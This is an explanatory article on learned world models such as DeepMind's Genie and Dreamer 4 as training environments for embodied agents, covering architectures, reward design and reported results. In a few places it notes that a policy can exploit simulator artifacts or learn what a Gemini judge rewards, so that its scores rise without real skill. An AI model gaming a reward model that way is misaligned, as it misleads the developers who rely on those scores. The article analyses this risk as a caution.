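# Learned World Models Such as Genie as Training Grounds for Embodied Agents

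## What a learned world model is and how an agent trains in one

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe next, given what the agent has observed and done so far. Developers train the network on recordings, mostly video, and then use it to generate frames one at a time in response to an agent's actions. The result works much like a video game, though nobody has programmed it. A prominent example is Google DeepMind's Genie, which turns a text description or a picture into a scene that a person or another AI system can move around in. Researchers want to use such generated worlds to train embodied agents, which are systems that perceive and act from a position in a physical or simulated space, such as robots, self-driving cars and game characters.

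### Written rules and learned predictions

A conventional physics or game engine stores a list of objects, each with a position, shape and speed, and applies written rules to them. Robotics researchers have long used such engines, including MuJoCo and Gazebo. *A Survey* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as explicit modeling of the physical world. When a simulated gripper pushes a cup, the engine looks up where both are, computes the contact, moves the cup and draws the result. The cup stays in memory even when the camera turns away.

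A learned world model need not keep any such list. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes its core as a conditional probability:

p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), where hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here o stands for an observation (usually a camera image), a for an action, and h for the history of both. To train the network, developers show it a recording up to some moment and adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the frame that actually came next. This objective includes no rules about cups or gravity. If cups fall in the generated world, it is because modeling them that way helped the network predict the recordings. Genie's two leads told Google's *Ask a Techspert* that the model simulates spilled water or a rolling ball without a game engine.

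Without the action in the formula, a network that predicts the next frame is a video predictor, and as Zhu points out, it averages over whatever the people in the recordings did. An agent can't learn from these predictions what its own choices cause. The formula also gives a probability, so the model can draw different next frames from the same past. Many models predict a compressed code for the frame instead of its pixels.

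Physics engines also get the world wrong. If someone guesses the wrong friction value, a robot that learned to grip in simulation can drop things in a real kitchen. An engineer can find that value and change it, but the corresponding mistake in a learned world model is spread over millions or billions of weights, and usually the only way to find it is to watch what the model generates.

### Rewards and how far ahead they count

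For example, a robot arm is in front of a table with a cup on it. Ten times a second, the arm receives a camera image and sends a small movement to its motors. The policy is the rule that chooses each movement based on the instruction "pick up the cup" and what the arm has observed. In this example it is a neural network. A reward is a number that scores each step, here 1 when the gripper lifts the cup and 0 otherwise. One run of the policy is called a rollout, whether the table is real or generated.

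Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward on average. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, give the standard quantity to maximize:

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps from now by γᵗ. These weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, sum to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count. The arm's horizon is ten steps, or one second, when γ = 0.9, and grows to ten seconds when γ = 0.99.

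*Dream to Explore* (2021) gives the formal reason for discounting, which is to keep an endless sum of rewards finite, but discounting also changes behavior. Suppose the arm can snatch at the cup, which takes 10 steps and works half the time, or approach it carefully, which takes 30 steps and works nine times in ten, and that a failed attempt ends the rollout. With γ = 0.9, snatching is worth 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17, and the careful approach is worth 0.9 × 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, so training favors snatching. Raising γ to 0.99 changes these values to about 0.45 and 0.67, and training then favors the careful approach.

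Horizons used in practice are longer. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) uses γ = 0.997 for Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the building and mining game Minecraft. This gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds at the game's 20 frames per second. Experienced human players need around 20 minutes, or some 24,000 actions, to collect a diamond, so at the start of the game the diamond adds almost nothing to the sum. Dreamer 4's developers supply much of the long-range plan themselves by splitting the route into smaller tasks and giving the agent a sequence of prompts that leads from one to the next.

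### The training loop

Dreamer 4 is also a good example of training inside a world model, because the whole procedure runs on recordings. Hafner and colleagues first train the world model on video of people playing, along with their mouse and keyboard actions. They then add two outputs to the network: a policy that imitates the recorded players, and a reward model that predicts from the frames whether a task has just succeeded. The training loop inside the world model then begins.

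1. Draw a short stretch of recorded frames as the starting point.
2. The policy picks an action.
3. The world model predicts the next frame from the history and that action.
4. The reward model scores the new frame.
5. The new frame joins the history, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the rollout reaches its set length. A further output, the value estimate, predicts the discounted reward still to come after that point.
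6. An update makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the value estimate predicted, and less likely if they turned out worse.
7. Start again from another recorded stretch.

For the robot arm, the loop would start from a few recorded images of the table and then simulate thousands of new reaches. In some systems, the model also predicts when an episode ends, for instance because the cup has fallen off the table.

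During this phase, Hafner and colleagues freeze the world model and update only the policy and the value estimate. A penalty keeps the policy close to the version that imitated human players. The agent does not play the real game until the final test.

The reward needs as much attention as the frames because a world model does not have to contain any notion of success. Genie 3, for example, gets no information about the agent's goal and simulates what follows from the agent's actions (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). Whoever trains an agent there has to supply the reward, which Zhu says could come from a learned reward predictor or a separate model that evaluates the images. Training can therefore go wrong in two places. The generated frames may show a lifted cup where a real one would have slipped, or they may correctly show the cup still on the table while the reward model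 scores it as lifted. Either error causes the policy update to treat a failed lift as a success.

### Training, testing and making recordings

Developers use the same kind of model in three ways. The first is the loop above, in which the policy trains in the generated world instead of the real one.

In testing, the policy stays fixed. Developers run it in the generated world and count how often it succeeds, so they can compare policies, or versions of one policy, before trying them in the real world. A world model that is good for training may not be suitable for testing. Training can start from whatever states the recordings contain, but *DreamTest* (2026), which adapts the Dreamer type of world model to search for an agent's failures, needs a model that can start an episode from a chosen configuration of the environment and predict whether the agent would fail there. Parker-Holder, Ball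 and colleagues (2024) show a simple custom-made test in *Genie 2*. They generated a scene with a red door and a blue door from a single image and told SIMA, a DeepMind agent that follows natural-language instructions in 3D games, to open one or the other.

Finally, a world model can produce recordings for a policy to imitate. A video model generates footage of a robot carrying out a task. The footage contains no motor commands, so a second network, called an inverse dynamics model, infers which action leads from each frame to the next. The policy then learns to copy those actions, without any reward.

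The distinction matters because an error in the world model does different damage in each case. Suppose generated cups are slightly too easy to grip. In a test, the policy scores too high. In generated recordings, the sloppy grip passes to the imitator unless someone reviews the recordings and removes the bad ones. In reinforcement learning, the policy can do worse than inherit the error. Each update moves it toward whatever scores well, so it may learn to steer toward the situations in which the cup is too easy to grip.

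The model's predictions can also guide a trained policy while the robot is operating. The robot proposes several movements, the model predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the most promising one. This is called planning, and it doesn't change the policy's weights.

### Why developers want generated worlds

The simplest reason to train in a world model is that reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and a physical robot makes them slowly, with someone putting the cup back each time. Zhu adds that exploratory actions can damage objects or break safety rules, and that many real situations never return to the same starting state. A half-trained policy is the most likely to make a bad mistake, which is why Hafner and colleagues wanted an agent that improves entirely from existing recordings.

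Engines already avoid those problems, but people have to build each world by hand, and contact between objects, cluttered homes and human behavior are hard to write rules for. Parker-Holder and colleagues argue that a shortage of rich and varied environments has traditionally held back the training of general embodied agents, and they present Genie 2 as a way to generate new ones from a single picture.

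A learned model can also draw on video that wasn't made for training. Hafner and colleagues trained a version of their model on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 of those hours. On one measure of image accuracy, it still scored 85 percent as high as a version given all the actions. It is very uncertain whether this result carries over from one video game to ordinary footage, but if it does, most of the knowledge in a world model could come from video that already exists in enormous quantities.

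DeepMind speaks of an "unlimited curriculum" of worlds for agents, which is a claim about how many worlds there can be, not how accurate they are. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list three limits of Genie 3: a narrow range of actions, interactions of a few minutes at most, and difficulty modeling several independent agents at once. A robot that has to hand a cup to a person would run into all three.

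### From 2018 to Genie 4

Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller paired with a predictive network in 1990. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) with first making the idea work at scale on images. Its agent learned to dodge fireballs entirely inside a network's imitation of the game Doom, then survived in the real game. Most earlier work had learned a model but still trained the agent in the actual environment, according to the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). Hafner's Dreamer agents took up the approach of training inside the model. DreamerV2 reached human-level play on Atari games, and in 2025 Dreamer 4 became the first agent to obtain Minecraft diamonds by learning from recordings alone. Genie grew out of large-scale video generation instead. The first version made 2D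 worlds, Genie 2 (December 2024) made 3D ones that lasted up to a minute, and Genie 3 (August 2025) ran in real time at 24 frames per second. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor with sound and more advanced physics in October 2026. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Writing before Genie 4, Hafner and colleagues judged that earlier Dreamer models were accurate only in narrow environments, while models like Genie 3 covered diverse scenes but still got the details of object interactions wrong.

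### What the agent takes with it

If a world model is trained on recordings with very few failed grasps, a cup in its generated kitchen may jump into the gripper whenever the gripper comes within a centimeter. The jump is an artifact, meaning a feature of the generated images or events that comes from the simulator and has no counterpart in reality. A policy trained there may learn to stop a centimeter short of the cup. It may also learn things that are true, such as that cups stand upright on tables and that reaching around a bottle works better than reaching through it. The training updates reinforce both kinds of lesson in the same way.

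The policy will also learn dispositions, which are stable tendencies in how an agent acts, including in situations it never met in training. If the arm with the short horizon snatches not only at this cup but also at glasses, knives and things in people's hands, snatching is a disposition, and it matters much more than a bad habit with one cup.

What do agents learn from generated worlds, true or false, and how much of it lasts after they leave? How much do designers determine this through the worlds, rewards and tests they choose? In the cup example, nobody chose the centimeter, but a designer did choose the discount factor that made the arm snatch, perhaps without thinking about snatching.

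## How Genie generates a world an agent can act in

A generated kitchen is only consistent if a cup stays where the robot arm left it, and that depends on how the model produces each frame and what it keeps from earlier ones. Google DeepMind has published a full architecture for only the first version of Genie, so an explanation of the later versions has to start there.

### The first Genie

A world model normally needs recordings that include the actions, but almost none of the vast amount of gameplay video on the internet comes with a log of the buttons the player pressed. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) used such video without action logs. They collected 55 million 16-second clips of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges, and kept 6.8 million, about 30,000 hours. The clips ran at 10 frames per second and measured only 160 by 90 pixels. The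 model has 10.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), split between a video tokenizer, a latent action model and a dynamics model.

The video tokenizer, which has 200 million parameters, compresses a clip into a grid of tokens for each frame. Each token is a number that points to one of 1,024 entries in a learned table. An encoder turns each small patch of the picture into a list of values and replaces that list with the nearest entry, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from the entries. Training makes the rebuilt frames resemble the originals. The totals from Bruce and colleagues work out to about 920 tokens per frame, in place of 43,200 color values. A frame's tokens also carry information about earlier frames, which improved the generated video. On a standard measure of distance from real video, the generated video scored 81.4 with this tokenizer and 114.5 with one that compressed each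 frame separately.

The latent action model, with 300 million parameters, infers the missing button presses. Its encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and outputs one of eight codes, which Bruce and colleagues call latent actions. Its decoder must predict the next frame from the code and the frames so far. Each code carries only three bits of information, far too little to describe the whole frame. The decoder can predict most of the next frame from the earlier ones, because the background stays put and a falling character keeps falling, but it can't predict what the player just decided to do. Training therefore pushes the code to represent the changes that the earlier frames don't determine, which in a platform game are largely whether the character went left, went right or jumped.

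However, this objective doesn't distinguish the player's actions from other changes that the earlier frames don't determine. A code could partly record an enemy entering from the edge of the screen, for example. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) rebuilds Genie as GenieRedux and adds a variant that takes the agent's real actions. This variant removes the uncertainty, but it only works on recordings with logged actions.

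To check that the codes control anything, Bruce and colleagues generated the same moment twice, once with the codes inferred from a real clip and once with random codes. They then compared both results with the real frame:

ΔₜPSNR = PSNR(xₜ, x̂ₜ) − PSNR(xₜ, x̂ₜ′)

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is higher when two images are more alike. Here xₜ is the real frame, x̂ₜ is the frame generated with inferred codes, and x̂ₜ′ is the frame generated with random codes. If the codes made no difference, the result would be around zero. At the fourth frame, it was 1.91 when the latent action model worked from raw pixels and 1.33 when it worked from tokens, which suggests that compressing the frames loses some of the movement.

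The dynamics model, which has 10.1 billion parameters, predicts the tokens of the next frame from the tokens of the frames so far and the latent action at each step. During training, the researchers hid at least half of the input tokens at random and adjusted the weights so that the true tokens became more probable. When generating, the model fills in a blank frame over 25 rounds, sampling tokens according to their probabilities. The researchers trained the tokenizer first and then the other two networks together, using 256 of Google's TPU chips for the final model.

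To play, a person supplies a starting image and picks a number from 0 to 7. The tokenizer encodes the image, the dynamics model predicts the next frame's tokens, and the tokenizer's decoder turns them into a picture. The player then picks another number, and the process repeats. Only the latent action model's table of eight codes is still needed, because the player now chooses the actions that the model inferred during training. The player doesn't know in advance what each number does, but Bruce and colleagues found that each number kept its meaning across different starting images, including children's sketches and photographs unlike anything in the training video.

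Genie's developers also trained a smaller version, with 2.5 billion parameters, on videos of robot arms without the recorded motor commands. It learned codes that moved the arm down, up and left, and it generated a bag of chips that crumpled when the arm touched it. This is encouraging for training robots from video, but eight codes allow only very coarse control of an arm, with none for gripping slightly harder.

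The best evidence that latent actions correspond to real ones comes from CoinRun, a platform game that was almost certainly not in the training data. Bruce and colleagues used the latent action model to label videos of expert play, then trained a policy to predict the expert's latent action from each observation. They needed only 200 examples with real button presses to map latent actions to buttons. The policy then solved as many levels as one trained on the expert's real actions. Because it learned by imitating recordings of the actual game, the result doesn't show that an agent can be trained inside a world Genie generates.

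Training an agent inside the first Genie would have been slow, because the model generated about one frame per second. The model's short memory would also have limited training, since it covered only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play.

### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

Genie 2 gave the player a keyboard and mouse in place of eight unlabeled buttons. It still starts from an image, but Parker-Holder and colleagues changed the encoder to compress each frame into continuous values instead of numbered tokens. The dynamics model generates the next frame by diffusion, starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of the player's action by comparing predictions made with and without the action and exaggerating the difference.

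Genie 2 produced 3D scenes at a much higher resolution, which Engadget's article *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* gives as 360 lines of pixels. It could also accurately redraw part of a scene when the camera turned away and then back. Most of DeepMind's examples lasted only 10 to 20 seconds, though, and in one outtake a ghost appeared in a garden while the player did nothing. The good-looking samples came from a slow version of the model. A distilled version, a faster network trained to imitate the slow one, ran in real time but with worse image quality.

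Genie 3 was the first to combine real-time play with 720p resolution, and it could start from text alone. At 24 frames per second, it has about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame while drawing on a growing history. Parker-Holder and Fruchter put its visual memory at about a minute, or roughly 1,440 frames, compared with 16 for the first Genie. In a May 2026 heise online interview, *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Parker-Holder described Genie as "more of a language model than a classic video model." A typical video generator produces the whole clip at once and can make the beginning fit the end, but Genie can't change an earlier frame because the agent has already acted on it.

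Genie 3 also introduced what DeepMind calls promptable world events, which let someone change a running world by typing a sentence, for example to make it rain or bring in a new character. A designer could use them in training to put a dog in front of a robot halfway through a run and see how its policy responded. The agent couldn't necessarily cause such events itself, and could do little more than move around. Google's public prototype, *Project Genie*, left these events out and limited each world to 60 seconds.

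With Genie 4, typed instructions became the main way to direct a scene, and other models help carry them out. Gemini Omni, Google's video model, anchors how things look and behave. Gangwar describes Gemini 3.8 Flash as a guide that splits a request into smaller steps, checks the frames as Genie generates them, and changes the steps if the user intervenes. One of DeepMind's sample prompts has a robot arm dispense liquid into a lab plate and then set off tiny sparks. The order matters, and a model that only continues the last few seconds of video could easily produce the sparks first. Genie 4 also generates sound, including footsteps, crowds and characters who talk to the player.

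According to DeepMind's Genie 4 page, its robotics experiment used Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, to write a plan for the robot. Genie 4 received the steps of this plan as text captions while it was generating, so these captions serve as the actions in the world model. DeepMind describes no input for motor commands, so a policy that outputs joint movements cannot send them to Genie. Agents like SIMA, which play through a keyboard and mouse, fit Genie much better than a robot arm does.

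Google opened Genie 4 to subscribers in November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*) and then to developers through the Gemini API (Google, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*). The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that the picture responds to a key press after 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a fast connection. With that delay, a robot arm that acts ten times a second would send two to five movements before it received the result of the first. DeepMind's own researchers presumably don't have to use the public service.

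DeepMind has not disclosed the size of Genie 2, 3 or 4, or how much video it trained them on. It hasn't explained where the keyboard actions paired with the training video came from, so outsiders can't tell whether a latent action model still supplies them. Nor has it published an architecture for Genie 3 or 4, or explained how they retrieve information from a minute earlier quickly enough to generate the next frame on time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call Genie 3's consistency "emergent", meaning it came out of training without anyone building it in.

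### Where the state of the world is

Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, uses a locked door to explain what is missing. A game engine stores the fact that the door is locked until something changes it. A model that works from a window of recent frames has no such entry. It computes

p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, oₜ, aₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, aₜ)

where k is the number of frames the window holds. Anything that happened earlier can affect the next frame only if something inside the window still carries a trace of it.

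Suppose an agent bolts a door, walks to the kitchen and comes back. A bolted door may look just like an unbolted one, so the only evidence is the few frames in which the agent turned the bolt. If those frames have left the model's context window, its prediction will depend on how doors behave in its training video, where most doors probably open when pushed. Whether the bolted door opens may then vary from run to run.

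Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft from the companies Decart and Etched, is an extreme case. It generates each frame from the previous one, and a frame full of blue sky contains almost no information about the landscape below. Willison (2024) noticed that the model created an entirely new world whenever the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground.

Genie's longer memory helps with this but doesn't solve it. Popular AI collected several changes that viewers had spotted in Google's own Genie 4 footage. A second castle appeared as the camera moved, a square tower became round within about 11 seconds, and a motorcyclist gained a helmet although Google's prompt described him without one. If Genie 4's memory is even roughly as long as Genie 3's, it still held the square tower, and the model failed to use it. These are a few viewers' observations and not a count of errors, but Google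 chose to publish these clips, so unpublished sessions are unlikely to be better. As Popular AI notes, such errors don't prove that Genie 4 has no internal map of the scene. It proposes a better test, which is to put an object behind a wall, leave, and come back to check on it, over many runs.

Errors also accumulate, because each generated frame becomes part of the history used to generate the next. Once a frame shows the square tower as round, later frames are generated from a history that includes a round tower. This accumulation is called drift, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter say it makes generating a world frame by frame harder than generating a finished video. They contrast Genie with methods such as Gaussian splatting, which keep the tower square by storing an explicit 3D representation of the scene. They argue that Genie's worlds are far more dynamic because nothing in them is fixed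 in advance.

In Genie 4, some of the state may sit outside the video model. If the Gemini guide records that the door is locked and supplies this information when the agent returns, the fact no longer depends on old frames. DeepMind credits Gemini with helping to keep the simulation coherent, but it hasn't explained what the guide stores, and none of it outlasts the session. According to ifeng, Genie 4 works from a rolling window, builds no lasting 3D objects and can't resume a session that has ended. A developer could save a frame and start a new world from it, but that world would lack the history behind the frame, including the fact that the door was locked.

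DeepMind acknowledges most of these limitations on its Genie 4 page. It reports that objects and details can shift, especially in longer runs, after several complicated edits, or when the user moves around a lot. It also lists interactions among several independent agents as unsolved, and Genie 4 can't reproduce real places exactly. Readable text often appears only if the prompt contains it, which would be a problem for a robot that has to find the salt by its label.

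DeepMind says Genie 4 supports around a minute of continuous interaction. Gangwar's figure of two minutes is probably the point at which Google cuts the session off, because ifeng reports that the developer documentation sets a limit of 120 seconds, with the best coherence in the first 45 to 90. It is safer to plan for a minute. It is also unclear whether Genie 4 lasts longer than Genie 3, which DeepMind credited with a few minutes. The claim that Genie 4 lasts "twice as long" matches a comparison with the public prototype's 60-second limit, which Google has since raised to three minutes. A minute is plenty for a policy with Dreamer 4's effective horizon of 333 steps, or about 14 seconds at Genie's frame rate, but too short for a 20-minute task like finding a diamond in Minecraft.

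### Worlds that an AI writes as code

Another way to get a new training world without a team building it is to have a language model write it for a physics engine. Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, gives the example of Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, which had to throw soda cans into a bin with a foot pedal. Argon, which was controlling the robot, wrote a copy of the bin, including its moving parts, for the MuJoCo engine and practiced balancing on three legs in simulation. Spot then stepped on the real pedal and dropped the cans in. Argon can also build such copies from a robot's camera footage, from video that a person recorded while doing a task, or from a sketch on paper.

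In the MuJoCo copy, the pedal has an exact angle at every moment. A developer can save the state, reload it and try a different step, which Genie 4 doesn't allow. But the copy is only as accurate as what Argon wrote. If the real pedal is stiffer than the simulated one, the practice is slightly wrong. This may be why Rao's prompt has Argon use the front cameras to check that the foot is centered before it presses down.

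Rao also had Argon work with a generated world, directing robot hands in video from Gemini Omni to arrange five Scrabble tiles into the word ARGON, which took 33 steps. Argon's instructions require it to state which parts of the table become empty after an object moves. MuJoCo needs no such statement because it stores each tile's position and updates it when the tile moves. With the video model, the text has to supply some of that state.

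Code is also much cheaper to run. ifeng puts Genie 4 at about $6.05 per minute, so a million frames, a modest amount for reinforcement learning, would cost around $4,200. The top tier allows ten sessions at once. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists Argon at $20 per million output tokens from December 2026. If writing a copy of the bin took 50,000 tokens, including failed attempts, it would cost a dollar, the price of about ten seconds of Genie 4. After that, the developer pays only for the computer that runs MuJoCo. These are list prices, and Google's own costs for training agents in Genie may be far lower.

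The money spent on Genie buys variety. Genie 4 can generate a river of satin, a crowded railway platform or a meadow in the wind from a paragraph of text, and the robot version of the first Genie learned from video how a chip bag crumples, without anyone writing equations for it. Heise online reports that the self-driving company Waymo uses Genie to simulate events such as an elephant on the road. In a simulation written in code, a person or a model has to specify every object and how it moves, which is hard to do well for cloth, smoke and crowds. Code works well for a pedal bin, because a few hinges and contacts determine whether pressing the pedal opens it. Genie is better suited to a kitchen with a child running through it, although simulating how a robot and a child react to each other is the kind of problem DeepMind lists as unsolved.

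## What agents have learned in generated worlds so far

An agent that opens the red door in a Genie world has shown that it can act there. This doesn't show that the agent improves with practice, or that any improvement carries over to worlds Genie didn't generate. Announcements often combine these three claims, but each needs a different experiment. Someone who wants a robot to load a real dishwasher mostly cares whether the improvement carries over.

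### Acting in a generated world

Acting is the easiest of these to demonstrate. When Google introduced Genie 3, it gave its SIMA agent goals to reach by moving around generated scenes, according to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. SIMA had learned its skills elsewhere, and so had its successor, SIMA 2, before it first entered a Genie world.

SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025) is a version of Google's small, fast model Gemini Flash-Lite that outputs key presses and mouse movements. It sees the same picture as a human player and gets no information about the game's internal state. Most of its training data came from people playing games, with their actions paired with text instructions. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. The training covered seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, and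 three research environments, and it greatly improved performance. Without this training, Flash-Lite completed only 3.2 percent of the automatically scored tasks in these ten environments, and the larger Gemini Pro only 7.0 percent.

The SIMA Team then put the agent into photorealistic streets and landscapes from Genie 3. It could walk to particular points of interest, although it had never trained in a generated world. The team gave examples but no success rate. The agent was also applying skills from hand-built games in generated worlds, whereas a robot would need to apply skills from generated worlds in the real one.

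Hafner and colleagues couldn't include Genie 3 in their comparison of Minecraft models because it accepts only camera actions and one general "interact" button. An agent can't open a crafting menu with those controls, so it can't learn to craft a pickaxe there.

### How SIMA 2 practices on its own

To improve without more human demonstrations, an agent needs a supply of tasks and some way to tell whether it has completed them. SIMA 2 gets both from other Gemini models.

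One Gemini model receives the current scene and proposes an instruction that SIMA 2 can probably carry out. SIMA 2 attempts it, and a separate Gemini model scores the video from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The SIMA Team adjusted it until the scores matched human preferences on a small set of recordings. SIMA 2 trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The first model can also receive the agent's latest results and assign more practice on whatever the agent does badly.

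The SIMA Team has better ways to check success outside Genie worlds. In a research environment, a program can look up whether a cube is off the ground. In a commercial game, it can often detect an on-screen message, such as a notice that the player has picked up some wood. A Genie world stores no position for the cube and usually displays no such message, so a person or a model has to judge the video. A model can score attempts in any world, but its mistakes directly affect training.

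### Practice in a commercial game

The SIMA Team first tried this loop in ASKA, a Viking village-building survival game that SIMA 2 had not previously been trained on. The game has unfamiliar menus and is fairly hard for beginners. People with general gaming experience who had never played it succeeded on about 32 percent of a sample of 25 tasks at their first attempt.

One experiment used a fixed list of tasks instead of the task setter, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening the menu of a workshop hut. At first, SIMA 2 scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it passed 50 on every task, and its average was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for several hours. However, the same Gemini model gave both the training rewards and the final scores, so SIMA 2 could have scored well by learning what that model rewarded,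 without getting much better at ASKA.

The other experiment used the full loop. The SIMA Team told the task setter to concentrate on skills that help a player advance in the game, and gave the agent extra practice with ASKA's crafting menu, which SIMA 2 had struggled with. A person then gave the trained agent instructions for working through the game's technology tree, the sequence of items a player must make to unlock others. The trained agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This is stronger evidence than the scores because the agent can build a shelter only if it has the materials the game requires, however the judge would score it.

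But ASKA is an ordinary game whose engine keeps track of every berry. The shelter is evidence that an agent can teach itself with Gemini's help, but it isn't evidence about learning in a generated world. A headline such as "SIMA 2 improves itself in virtual worlds" covers both the ASKA and Genie results, though the ASKA results are much better established.

### Practice in Genie 3

For the Genie experiment, the SIMA Team divided Genie 3 worlds into urban ones for training and natural ones for testing. Most tasks were to find something, such as a lollipop in a candy store. The agent, SIMA 2, attempted the urban tasks, Gemini scored videos of the attempts, and the agent trained on the results. Its scores rose on nearly all of the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also beat the original SIMA 2 on most of the natural tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom, though it had never practiced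 them.

This is good evidence that an agent can improve inside Genie, and that the improvement extends beyond the worlds it practiced in. The SIMA Team calls it a first, preliminary example.

It is harder to tell what the agent got better at. It may have learned to search unfamiliar places more systematically, which would help it almost anywhere. It may instead have learned how far Genie's camera turns for a given mouse movement, which would help in every Genie world but perhaps nowhere else. Or it may have learned to wander less. The rubric gives credit for avoiding unnecessary actions, so the agent could gain points this way without finding many more lollipops. Any guess, including mine, could easily be wrong, because the same model generated both the natural and urban worlds and Gemini scored both.

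Researchers could narrow this down fairly simply by returning the Genie-trained agent to ASKA, where a program can check whether it has picked up the berries, and comparing it with an agent that had practiced the same amount in ordinary games. The SIMA Team reports no test of the Genie-trained agent outside Genie.

### Practice that carried over to the real game

Dreamer 4 practiced only in a learned model of Minecraft, and Hafner and colleagues then tested it in the actual game. They trained it in three stages and took steps in each to keep the generated game faithful to the real one.

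In the first stage, a network with 2 billion parameters learned to predict the recorded Minecraft video from the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. To test the model, Hafner and colleagues had a person try 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall, riding a boat and looking away from an object and back. The person completed 14 of them, but only 5 in the larger version of Oasis, the imitation of Minecraft that fails to preserve the landscape when the player looks at the sky. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in a large structure that nobody had built, so an agent practicing there could wrongly learn that placing a few blocks is enough to build a wall.

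The second stage added the policy and the reward model. The recordings came with a log of game events, which Hafner and colleagues used to define 20 tasks and mark when a player completed one. Dreamer 4's rewards are therefore based on logged game events, unlike SIMA 2's, which are based on a model's rating of a video.

Half of the clips in this stage showed a player completing one of the tasks, and the other half were drawn at random from the recordings. The policy learned to imitate only the successful clips, while the frame predictor learned only from the random ones. If the predictor had also trained on the successful clips, it would have seen success far too often and made it too common in the generated game. Hafner and colleagues also prevented the frame predictor from using the task. Otherwise it could have learned that iron tends to appear when the task is to find iron, and the agent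 would have practiced in a world where iron appeared because it was assigned to find it.

In the third stage, the policy practiced in the model by reinforcement learning. The update minimizes

L = (1−α) · mean over D⁻ of ln π(a|s) − α · mean over D⁺ of ln π(a|s) + β · mean of KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives action a in situation s. D⁺ contains the generated steps that turned out at least as well as the value estimate predicted, and D⁻ contains the rest. Reducing L makes the actions in D⁺ more probable and those in D⁻ less probable. The last term penalizes moving away from π₀, the version of the policy that imitated human players. Hafner and colleagues set α to 0.5 and β to 0.3.

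The policy update ignores how much better or worse than expected a step turned out. Hafner and colleagues chose this so that tasks with large rewards wouldn't outweigh the others. It should also mean that if an error in the generated game makes a step's outcome absurdly good, that step changes the policy no more than one that went slightly better than expected.

In the final test, the agent played 1,000 hour-long episodes of real Minecraft, each starting with nothing in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and it obtained a diamond in 0.7 percent. With only seven diamonds, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 1.4 percent. Only about one in forty episodes that reached an iron pickaxe ended with a diamond. Finding one usually takes a long search underground, which is probably hard for an agent with a memory of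 less than ten seconds.

Other agents trained without playing the game did worse. OpenAI's VPT, which imitated 270,000 hours of YouTube videos with inferred actions, made sticks in 53 percent of episodes and rarely got further. Hafner and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 to imitate the same players as Dreamer 4, and the resulting vision-language-action model made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of episodes.

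Practice in the generated game doesn't account for the whole difference between 11 and 29 percent, since the two agents also started from different networks. Imitation alone worked better when it started from the video predictor than when it started from Gemma 3, so learning to predict Minecraft was useful even before the agent practiced in the generated game. The most informative comparison is between Dreamer 4 before and after the third stage, because only the practice differs. Hafner and colleagues found that practice raised the agent's success rate in the real game and helped it reach each milestone sooner. Its advantage over agents that only imitated was larger for harder milestones.

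The improvement carried over to the real Minecraft, as it had on a smaller scale with the fireball-dodging agent of 2018. But the world model had learned from recordings of Minecraft, the same game the agent was tested in. Hafner and colleagues therefore tested whether practice in a learned copy of a game carries over to the real game despite the differences between the two, not whether it helps in a different game. Even this test is difficult to set up for Genie, because a generated world like the candy store with the lollipop has no original in which to test the agent.

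An earlier Dreamer agent had an easier route to diamonds because it played the real game throughout training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) trained agents on Minecraft without any human recordings, and every agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. When such an agent tries something that its world model predicts badly, the game supplies the correct outcome, and the model can learn from it. Dreamer 4 had no such corrections, which makes its seven diamonds more relevant to robots that can't safely practice in the real world.

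### How many recorded actions this takes

The diamond agent's world model trained on recordings that included every player's actions. The finding that 100 hours of actions are nearly enough comes from a separate experiment that measured how closely predicted frames matched real ones, without training an agent.

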